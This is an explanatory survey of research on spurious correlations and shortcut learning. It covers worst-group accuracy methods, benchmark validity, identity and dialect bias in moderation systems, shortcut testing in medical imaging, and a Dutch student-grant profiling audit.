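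Yang and colleagues also found a way to choose a model using only class labels. On six datasets, stopping training when worst-class accuracy peaked gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of the best possible stopping point, while stopping when average accuracy peaked gave one 15 points below. This qualifies the earlier conclusion that validation group labels are essential, since much of the loss came from selecting by average accuracy.

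### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer papers mostly try to match or beat group DRO with fewer group labels. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects worst-group accuracies and arranges them by the group labels each method needs. The table shows a selection. XRM infers groups automatically, then runs group DRO on them. GSR retrains the last layer after weighting training examples by their estimated influence on the result.

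| Method | Group labels it uses | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| XRM with group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% | 72.2% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | 69.3% |
| DFR | Validation set, for tuning and fitting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| GSR | Validation set, for tuning and fitting | 92.9% | 87.0% | 71.7% |
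| ProME | Validation set, for tuning and fitting | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Group DRO | Training set, plus validation set for tuning | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |

All scores except ProME's come from the original papers, which tuned their models differently. On the two image datasets, the best methods are within a few points of group DRO's 2019 results. Labelling requirements have changed more than scores. For Waterbirds, group DRO needs group labels for 4,795 training images and 1,199 validation images, while DFR and ProME need only the validation labels. The table does not cover MultiNLI, where group DRO's 78% was well ahead of simple balancing.

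ProME first trains the network normally for a short period, then averages its features for each class. It splits the training examples into two halves by how much closer each one is to its own class's average than to the other class's. Examples that contradict the shortcut tend to fall into the less typical half. ProME then continues training with a penalty for performing differently on the two halves. Finally, it fits a new last layer to several saved versions of the network, as in DFR, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

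The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that most of the gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes from this last stage. Four variants of the earlier training scored between 69.0% and 81.2% before the last layer was replaced and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. After the replacement, the variant without the penalty scored 90.7%, about the same as the one with it (90.3%).

The lead on CivilComments is harder to interpret because ProME's 78.7% is for the 16-group version, while DFR's 70.1% is for the four-group version. In a shorter training run on CivilComments, the variants were again almost equal, within 0.34 points of each other, so the way ProME splits the training data probably does not explain its lead.

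Wang and colleagues also measured how much the held-out data contribute by fitting the last layer of the same networks to balanced data from either the training set or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images compared with 56 in Waterbirds, the corresponding figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. When a minority group is very small, a modest number of labelled examples that the network has not trained on can therefore improve worst-group accuracy more than group labels for the training set.

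## How far the benchmark results carry over to other data

Methods that do well on one dataset often do not do well on others, which limits how far benchmark scores can guide the choice of a method for a new dataset. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for the methods in SubpopBench. Last-layer retraining (DFR) was the best method on Waterbirds and the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied surroundings. Scores on these two benchmarks were negatively correlated, and even those on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated. Scores varied about as much on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, so a shared ceiling does not explain the disagreement.

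Benchmark results for text can also fail to carry over to other data. In *UNMASK* (2026), DFR was the best method on the 16-group version of CivilComments, with a worst-group accuracy of about 72%, but it did no better than ordinary training on language inference, the task in MultiNLI. *UNMASK* attributes this to shortcuts that are sentence patterns spread across three classes, which a new last layer cannot reweight.

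### What makes a benchmark valid

Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a benchmark. Ordinary training must produce clearly different accuracies across groups, since otherwise there is no failure to correct. Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies. The benchmark must also agree most closely with others that pose a similar problem, a property called convergent validity.

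To decide which problems are similar, they compare two models on the test cases of the worst group. One is an ordinary model, and the other weights each training example in inverse proportion to the size of its group:

K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

If the reweighted model gives the correct label a 60% chance in a single case and the ordinary model gives it 20%, K for that case would be log 3, or about 1.1. A high K means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K depends both on how closely each feature correlates with the label and on how easily the model can learn that feature. A model that receives only grey images, for example, cannot use colour, however closely colour tracks the label. On altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose when Bell and colleagues added noise to the birds and fell when they added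 noise to the backgrounds.

The table shows some of their results. Spread is the standard deviation in percentage points. The last column measures how quickly agreement with other benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows, and higher values are better.

| Benchmark | K | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
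| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, a benchmark for reliance on photo backgrounds, fails all three requirements. MultiNLI fails only the third, but the case against it is weaker than it looks in the table because the test for that requirement compares its K with those of the other benchmarks. Most of those use image networks, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing K between an image network and a language model. CelebA passes all three, but they oppose its use because its binary gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, could harm people who do not fit them.

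Their advice is to calculate K for the new dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and use the method that does best there. They tested this by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. The advice gave the best result, or tied for it, on five of the eight, but never by more than about 1 point. On MetaShift, which contains indoor and outdoor photographs of cats and dogs, the method it chose scored 7.7 points below the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks. Even the closest benchmark was not very similar to MetaShift, with a K of 0.80 compared with 0.18. Across the eight datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 71.8% with the closest-benchmark rule, 72.3% with the best method over valid benchmarks and 71.5% with the best method over all benchmarks. Choosing the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks therefore seems at least as good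 a rule, and it is simpler.

Calculating K also requires group labels for the new dataset. A developer who has them could skip the benchmarks and compare methods directly on validation data, if that data includes enough minority cases.

### When minority examples are scarce

The standard benchmarks have plenty of minority-group images in their validation sets. CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men, and the one for Waterbirds shows each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Delzer and Bender tested five methods under harsher conditions, which they consider realistic for fields such as medicine. They used small image datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the main version of each dataset, the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of the images in both sets, so each minority group had 8 training images and 2 validation images. In a second version, only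 one class had a minority group. They also used a collection of 1,507 images of ovarian follicles without changing its proportions, for a total of nine datasets.

High validation accuracy was misleading under these conditions. One task was to find cancer in tissue images from two hospitals, whose images differed in colour. A network trained in the ordinary way was 99% accurate on the validation images, but its test accuracy averaged 55.3% over the four groups and was 9.2% in the worst group.

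Delzer and Bender applied each correction method to the same ordinarily trained networks. Besides DFR and group DRO, they tested P-ClArC, which removes the direction associated with the spurious feature from the network's internal representation, and RR-ClArC, which penalises sensitivity to that direction. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates new training images. They ran the four methods that need group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels estimated by software that clusters images by what influenced the network's decisions. The table gives accuracy averaged over groups and then over datasets.

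| Method | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Same five, estimated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 84.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |

The last column makes the estimated labels look better than they are, because it leaves out four datasets for which the software produced no usable labels. Even among the five datasets it includes, label quality varied greatly. In one, only 20% of the images that the software placed in a minority group belonged there.

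Some of the differences between results with true and estimated labels are probably due to luck in choosing settings. On a dataset of artificial squares, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with estimated labels and 79.6% with true ones, even though the estimated labels were almost perfect. On the follicle images, its score fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

A group with two validation images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a developer tries 50 settings, and each gives a model with 50% accuracy in both minority groups. Each model has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four minority images correctly. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − (15/16)⁵⁰, or 96%. A model with 90% accuracy in both groups would miss at least one of the four images 34% of the time, so the developer could choose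 a much worse model over it. Trying more settings makes this mistake more likely. Delzer and Bender suggest that group DRO gave steadier results partly because it had few settings to tune.

CFKD avoids the shortage of minority images by making more of them:

1. For each image, generate altered versions that change the network's answer.
2. Ask a teacher, such as a human expert, whether the true class has changed as well.
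3. If it has not, add the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. Retrain the last layer on the enlarged dataset.

If a network relies on a watermark, for example, many of the altered images will differ only in the watermark, and these fill the minority groups. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. On the version of the hair-colour task with one minority group, it raised average group accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2%, while no other method exceeded 78.6%. On the version of the tissue images with one minority group, it did not help, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find the reason, since judging the altered images takes expert knowledge of tissue.

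The comparison probably overstates CFKD's advantage. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not receive. Bender is also the lead author of the work that introduced CFKD. DFR had to reuse training images, usually just 32. The network already classified most of these perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On the follicle images, where DFR had 93 images per group, it reached 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%.

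### Label errors and changes within a group

Even the results on Waterbirds are inexact, because some of its labels are wrong. The dataset labels three land species, the western wood-pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark, as waterbirds, so a classifier that correctly identifies them as land birds is marked wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1% when the labels were corrected. This 3.5-point change is twice the difference between group DRO and the best method in the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues. Small differences between leading methods on Waterbirds are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

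Jo and colleagues also tested what happens when a minority group changes between training and use. In CelebA, they trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data, and a version of DFR fitted to training data fell from 80.7% to 50.3%. This kind of change had much less effect on Waterbirds. When the waterbirds on land were only waterfowl such as mallards in training and only seabirds such as gulls in the test, group DRO still reached 91.7%.

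Group DRO protects against a change in how common each group is, but it assumes the cases within each group stay the same. Jo and colleagues relax this assumption by training on the worst small change to each example's internal features. The permitted change is proportional to 1/√n for a group of n examples, so it is larger for smaller groups. Their method reached 72.1% on blond men with glasses, recovering less than half of what group DRO had lost. A minority group of a few dozen examples is unlikely to include every variation that matters, and the group label does not show which ones are missing.

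### Which groups to balance

The benchmark experiments also assume that the developer knows which groups to use. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when the developer does not, in experiments modelled on the chest-drain case. They built four datasets, each with a label, a spurious feature and a second attribute. In the chest X-ray dataset, these were fluid around the lung, a pacemaker and the patient's sex. The spurious feature matched the label in 95% of cases in one attribute group and 80% in the other, so a classifier that relied on it would do better in the first group. The test data contained all eight combinations of label, spurious feature and attribute equally often.

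The next table shows accuracy in the worse-off of the two attribute groups (for example, women and men), averaged over the four datasets and two methods (group DRO and resampling).

| Groups used in training | Accuracy in the worse-off attribute group |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% |
| Second attribute | 69.4% |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% |
| Spurious feature and label | 77.9% |
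| Spurious feature and label, half of the group labels wrong | 74.1% |
| Spurious feature, label and second attribute | 79.2% |
| Random groups | 69.3% |

Balancing the attribute groups did not help the worse-off group, but balancing the four combinations of spurious feature and label did. This is because the spurious feature matches the label in 87.5% of the training set, and each attribute group already makes up half of the data, so balancing the groups leaves that figure unchanged. Balancing the four combinations reduces it to 50%. In general, the closer a grouping could bring the training data to the balanced test data, the better it worked, and the correlation between the two ranged from 0.73 to 0.97.

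A hospital that responds to a gap between women and men by balancing the sexes could therefore be correcting for the wrong variable. This fits the earlier finding by Weng and colleagues that, in one dataset, pneumothorax classifiers trained only on women still did better on men. Across the four mitigation methods that Alloula and colleagues tested, grouping by the second attribute lowered overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. They conclude that it may be better not to intervene when the cause of a gap is unknown. The average loss in the table is only about a point, but some unsuitable groupings lowered AUROC by 0.08 or more.

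Errors in the group labels hurt results less than choosing the wrong groups did. Results got worse once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, but group DRO and resampling still beat ordinary training even with half of them wrong. Delzer and Bender's study found poorer results with estimated labels, which is compatible with this because a few errors matter much more in a group of eight.

Leaving a relevant group out can also cause harm. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that, for at least one group, omitting it from group DRO's list means that either ordinary training already solves the reduced problem or some solution to that problem has a higher error in the omitted group than ordinary training does. In their experiments on a registry of heart patients, Just Train Twice had much lower worst-group accuracy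 than ordinary training when it had no group labels for tuning.

### Vision-language models

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from millions or billions of captioned web images and can classify a picture without further training by choosing the written description that fits it best. Used this way, a model can't learn a shortcut from a small, skewed training set, but it may have learned similar shortcuts from the web.

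Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 such models. On CelebA, the models trained on DFN-5B, a large filtered collection, averaged 86.2% worst-group accuracy without any training on the task. Group DRO, which used group labels for the whole training set, reached 88.9%. For this shortcut, a good pretrained model can therefore achieve much of what the special training methods do.

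The results were much less consistent on UrbanCars. Its images show a city or country car, and the two spurious features are the background (city or country) and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. Three models with similar accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (83.0% to 85.0%) had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. The next table shows how performance varied with model size and the amount of training data.

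| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger but otherwise matched model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

On UrbanCars, accuracy rose with model size in 12 of the matched comparisons and fell in 13, so the last figure does not mean that larger models are reliably worse. The choice of training data seems to matter more. Models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point difference to curation alone, but the models in the two averages also differ in design. When models of the same design were compared, those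 trained on curated data were also more accurate.

*From What to How* (2025) reports a more favourable effect of model size. Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at distinguishing real members of a class from images that merely shared a spurious feature with it. However, the study measured AUROC instead of worst-group accuracy and covered a narrower range of models. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) notes that low accuracy on unusual backgrounds may partly reflect confusion between similar classes, so some of the variation on such benchmarks may not come from shortcuts.

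Chatbots that accept images have also relied on shortcuts. *SpurLens* (2025) found a significant gap linked to spurious features in every such model it tested on Waterbirds, although the dataset's artificial images may have caused some of the errors. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of spurious correlation from errors made by GPT-4o. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the questions correctly, and fine-tuning on varied examples raised accuracy to 78.4%. The starting score was low partly because the test was built from a model's mistakes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these error rates are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

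### Language models as text classifiers

A language model can classify comments from a written instruction, so a developer can try to help the worst-off group by rewording the prompt. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested this with Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases. With the starting prompt, balanced accuracy on CivilComments was lowest for comments that mention white people, at 66.5%. At least one of the two accuracies for that group must be 66.5% or lower, so the model's accuracy on its worst combination of identity and label was below the roughly 72% that DFR achieved with much smaller fine-tuned models. The test sets and groups differ somewhat, but Gemma's greater size and general ability clearly did not remove the problem here.

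The best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by 1.9 points. Marchenko and Somov calculated that the best of 36 equally good prompts would appear to gain 2.7 points on average by chance alone. Worst-group accuracy can also hide a real improvement. In a test on toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy by 6.1 points for Amharic, which initially had the lowest score. The worst-group figure rose by only 2.4 points because German now had the lowest score.

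Four of the optimised prompts significantly improved Gemma's performance on the group where it had initially done worst. None of these gains carried over when Marchenko and Somov used the same prompts with GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts significantly reduced performance on that group for at least one of the other models.

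## Tests for the cause of a gap and searches for unlabelled groups

Balancing the wrong groups can leave a gap unchanged or make it worse, so a developer should find out what causes a gap before trying to close it. The most direct test is to change the suspected feature in an input, leave everything else as it was, and check whether the classifier's output changes. Removing a chest drain from an X-ray without leaving other traces is difficult, but changing a feature of a sentence may take only one word.

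### Swapping words in text classifiers

Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018 that a comment filter can learn to treat identity terms as signs of toxicity, and proposed measuring this with artificial test sentences, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts. They built the sentences from templates in which only the identity term varies. If a classifier gives "I am a gay man" a much higher toxicity score than "I am a straight man", the identity term must be responsible, because nothing else differs.

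Template sentences are short and unnatural, so Borkan and colleagues developed measures for real comments in 2019. One measure is the chance that a random toxic comment that does not mention an identity gets a higher toxicity score than a random harmless comment that does. A low value means that the classifier often ranks harmless mentions of the identity above toxic comments. But comments that mention a group can differ from other comments in many ways, so a low value indicates a problem but does not show that the identity term causes it.

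Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used swaps to test five commercial moderation services in 2024. They compared terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones in 25,738 sentence pairs from the 2018 templates and 9,190 pairs from HateXplain, a collection of real posts. In HateXplain, 85% of sentences with a neutral term for a marginalised group were labelled as hate speech, so a classifier trained on them could learn to treat the term itself as a sign of hate speech.

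Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the score in all five services. "Gay" had the largest effect, adding an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". The effects for women and Black people were fairly small, and terms for Latino people usually got lower scores than "white". Swaps generally changed the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones. A sentence that already scores 0.95 has little room to rise, so a test that uses only hateful sentences could miss the effect.

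If swapping a word leaves a classifier's score unchanged, the test rules out only that word as the cause of a gap. Google's service had extreme false-alarm rates for some groups. It flagged 385 of 400 test sentences about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it was wrong about at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues expected the word "Muslim" to raise the service's scores considerably, but the swap test showed no large effect. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false alarms.

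### Language models as moderators

General-purpose language models are now also used to moderate content, and they often differ in which groups they protect. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven models on statements about 125 groups and found systematic differences in how the models judged identical content.

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models in September 2026 with 421 templates from HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate-speech classifiers. Each template had a version for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Wang and Song compared errors within each template:

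excess error = average over templates of (error for this group − average error for the other six)

An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. If a model misses only the version about women among a template's seven versions, the template adds 1 to the excess error for women. If it misses all seven, the template adds 0, because the difficulty came from the wording rather than the group.

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. Researchers reported a similar gap in much smaller fine-tuned classifiers in 2021. HateCheck's definition of hate speech lists sex as a protected characteristic but does not list immigration status. Adding this definition to the prompt reduced the two models' gaps for women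 to 6.7 and 2.6 points, though neither change was statistically significant. Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

The false alarms had a different explanation. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Among statements built from identical templates, the excess was 3.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the difference came from reclaimed slurs (insults that members of the group use among themselves), which HateCheck includes for only some groups. They accounted for 8 of the 13 false alarms about Black people. Retraining the model to ignore the word "Black" would therefore not help much, though it would still wrongly remove posts with reclaimed slurs.

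### When a swap changes the meaning

Hartmann and colleagues give two conditions for a clean test. The two swapped terms must have equivalent meanings apart from the group they name, and neither may interact with the rest of the sentence. The second condition fails if a tester replaces "Muslim" with "Christian" in "My Muslim neighbour is fasting for Ramadan", because the new sentence is odd and that alone could change the score.

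Slurs fail the first condition because they add an insult, so comparing a slur with a neutral term would not isolate the effect of the group. Tests that use slurs can still show how a system handles them. According to a page from the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes tested sentences that say something kind about a group but use a slur for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and Mistral's moderation service treated the slurs as harmful whatever the context, while other systems seemed to go by the overall sentiment.

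Some HateCheck templates are also open to doubt. Hy4 missed "I really can't stand women like you", which it described as personal dislike of an individual, but flagged the version about trans people as an attack on a group. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. Wang and Song conclude that the model applied a different standard to women. But people may more readily understand "women like you" as an insult to one person, so the swap may change the likely meaning as well as the group. This can't explain every miss, because Hy4 also failed to flag "Women are just so sickening", which is clearly about women in general. A model's explanation also may not describe how it reached its answer, and Wang and Song treat the explanations only as the models' stated criteria.

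### Dialect and biased labels

Dialect affects whole sentences, so a tester cannot change it by swapping one word, and the early evidence came mostly from comparing different texts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* summarises a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that features of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. That year, Davidson and colleagues found a similar racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

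The labels were part of the problem. When Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Comparing false-alarm rates on a test set with the same biased labels will therefore understate the harm, and reweighting the training examples will not correct the labels.

The difference persists in classifiers that people still use. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, gave texts in African American English average scores 1.8 times as high for toxicity and 8.8 times as high for "identity hate" as texts in standard American English. Comparing averages can mix the effect of dialect with that of topic unless the texts in both dialects have the same content.

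Pairs of texts with the same content come closer to changing only the dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used pairs built from machine translations and from texts written by people to test reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. On average, the reward models agreed with human preferences 4% less often for texts in African American English than for their mainstream counterparts, and they often gave the African American English texts lower scores. A translation can still change the tone or drop a nuance, so the quality of the pairs limits how much of the difference a tester can attribute to dialect.

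Another approach adds information about the speaker without changing the statement. In *Who Speaks Matters* (2024), mentioning the speaker's ethnicity, or suggesting it through dialect, changed some of the hate-speech classifications made by four language models. How often this happened depended on the kind of marker, the ethnicity and the size of the model. But a changed classification is not always a mistake, because a reclaimed slur can be harmless from one speaker and abusive from another.

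### Information a model contains but does not use

Age, sex and race can affect an entire medical image, so there is no single detail to swap. Researchers have instead tested whether the trained network encodes these attributes. They usually freeze the network and train a simple model, called a probe, to predict an attribute from the outputs of the network's last internal layer. If the probe can predict a patient's age, the network encodes age.

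A network can encode an attribute without using it. Suppose the last layer of a network contains two numbers, where h₁ measures fluid around the lung and h₂ tracks the patient's age. A probe can predict age well from h₂, but if the network calculates its disease score as 3 × h₁ + 0 × h₂, age has no effect on the score.

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, showed the difference with networks that detect fluid around the lung. They compared networks that encoded age about equally well, as measured by probes whose age estimates were off by 8.5 to 9.5 years on average. Some networks were trained on data in which patients with and without fluid had similar ages, and others on data in which patients with fluid were much older.

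Brown and colleagues measured the gap by using logistic regression to estimate how the true and false positive rates changed with age. They called the average size of the two coefficients "separation". A separation of s means that, among patients with the same true label, the odds of a positive answer change by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of age. Separation averaged 0.0016 for the networks trained on balanced ages, a 1.6% change in the odds per decade. It averaged 0.0384 for the other networks, a 47% change. Both sets of networks had about the same amount of age information, so that could not explain the difference in separation.

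A network must encode an attribute to use it as a shortcut, so a probe's failure to find the attribute is weak evidence that the network doesn't use it, although a more powerful probe might find it. A probe that finds the attribute shows only that the network could use it. Later medical imaging research found that models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups, but both could have a common cause.

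### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues therefore varied the encoding and observed whether the gap changed. Their procedure, shortcut testing, works as follows:

1. Add a second output to the network that predicts the attribute, such as age, from the same internal features as the disease.
2. Train many versions of the network. In some, training rewards features that help to predict age, and in others it penalises them. The strength of the reward or penalty varies.
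3. Measure how well a probe can predict age in each version, and how large the gap is.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two.

If the network uses age as a shortcut, versions that encode age more strongly should have larger gaps. Each experiment used 125 networks, five trained at each of 25 strengths. The table shows the main results, with signs set so that a positive correlation means stronger encoding goes with a larger gap.

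| Condition and attribute | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation of encoding with gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung, age | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Same, with the link to age strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Same, with the link to age removed | Close to zero | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart, race | – | 0.47 | < 0.001 |
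| Acne, age | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The second and third rows show checks of the method. Brown and colleagues dropped some patients from the training data to strengthen or remove the link between age and fluid, and the test results changed as expected. With the strengthened link, the networks that encoded age least had about half the usual gap and were only slightly less accurate. Removing the link by balancing the data made the networks fairer without lowering overall AUROC. In the networks for enlarged hearts, suppressing information about race also reduced the gap without making the networks less accurate.

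In dermatology, the acne classifier detected acne much less often in older patients. It also encoded age strongly, as one might expect from the large age difference in the training data. But the gap did not change significantly when the strength of that encoding changed. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including acne that looks different in older patients, too few examples of such cases and less reliable labels. Adding examples of acne in older patients would address the first two better than removing age information from the network.

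The acne result doesn't rule out a small contribution from a shortcut. Its correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 for fluid around the lung, although only the second is significant at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. Training more networks could make even a very weak correlation significant. Brown and colleagues say the test detects whether a shortcut is present but doesn't measure how much of the gap it causes. A developer should also look at how much the gap shrinks in the networks that encode the attribute least.

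The test also requires group labels, enough patients in each group to estimate the gap reliably, and training changes that widely vary how strongly the model encodes age. Suppressing that encoding can also remove signs of disease that correlate with age. Brown and colleagues partly allow for this by counting an effect as a shortcut only if it widens the gap without considerably improving performance.

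### Groups that nobody has labelled

Input swaps and shortcut tests both start from a suspected cause. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the term hidden stratification for cases in which a class contains unlabelled subgroups on which a classifier performs very differently, such as pneumothoraces with and without a chest drain. They described three ways to look for such subgroups. Experts can list and label the important ones in advance, experts can review the classifier's errors for a pattern, or an algorithm can cluster similar cases. A radiologist's review of errors revealed the problem with drains, which a list made in advance would have found only if someone had thought to include drains.

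Clustering explanation maps combines the second and third approaches. An explanation map marks how much each part of an image contributed to the network's answer. For films that a network classifies as pneumothorax, one cluster of maps might highlight the edge of the lung and another a tube in the chest. A doctor who looks at a few films from the second cluster would quickly recognise the tube as a chest drain. Clustering the images by appearance would not show which parts of them influenced the network's answer.

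The method works less well for features that cover the whole image, such as a colour tint, because the map has no particular spot to highlight. The clusters can also be unreliable, as were some of the group labels that Delzer and Bender estimated with software of this kind.

### Subsets where better models do worse

Models that are more accurate on data from one source are usually more accurate on data from another. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this overall pattern can hide large subsets where models that do better on the first source do worse on the second. This matters because some researchers have taken the overall pattern as evidence that harmful spurious features are rare in practice, since a model that relied on them should do well on the first source and badly on the second.

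Suppose model A is more accurate than model B at the first hospital. At a second hospital, A is correct for 90% of one group of 700 patients and B for 75%. For the other 300 patients, A is correct for 50% and B for 65%. Overall, A is 78% accurate and B is 72% accurate, so the second hospital would choose A, even though it is less accurate for those 300 patients.

The method for finding such subsets, OODSelect, has four steps:

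1. Train many models on data from the first source and measure their accuracy there.
2. Record which examples from the second source each model gets right.
3. Search for a subset of a chosen size in which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with accuracy on the first source.
4. Check the correlation in models that played no part in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset. In some datasets, the subset with a negative correlation made up more than half of the examples from the second source. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data.

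The search might simply collect difficult examples. Salaudeen and colleagues tested this by selecting the examples that models most often got wrong, and found that the correlation on those examples was close to zero instead of negative. The results also held, though less strongly, when the models used for the search and for the check had different designs. Wrong labels could still explain some of the examples, because a better model will contradict more of the wrong labels and so appear less accurate on those examples, which produces the same negative correlation.

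A subset of 5,000 chest X-rays differed significantly from the full second dataset in the proportions of patients by sex, race and presence of support devices. Support devices include tubes and pacemakers, so the difference is consistent with shortcuts like the chest drain, but it does not prove that the devices caused the errors. Most of the other datasets had no such information about their examples. Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent.

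*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined what happens when the link between an example's source and its label changes after training. Worst-group accuracy on data like the training data did not reliably predict worst-group accuracy after the change, but the size of the change did.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

Searches for unlabelled groups are also useful when privacy law prevents an auditor from obtaining group labels. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested such a search on a system that the Dutch education agency DUO used from 2012 to 2023. DUO used the system's risk scores to find students who claimed the grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. The system used fixed rules rather than machine learning, but it could disadvantage a group in the same way as a classifier that uses a proxy.

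The score depended mainly on the student's type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. For example, an 18-year-old in the lowest level of vocational education who lived 500 metres from their parents got 1.2 × 100 = 120 points. A university student of the same age who lived 30 kilometres away got 0.8 × 35 = 28. DUO classed scores of 60 or more as high risk and used the risk categories to help choose whom to investigate. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background and announced €61 million in compensation.

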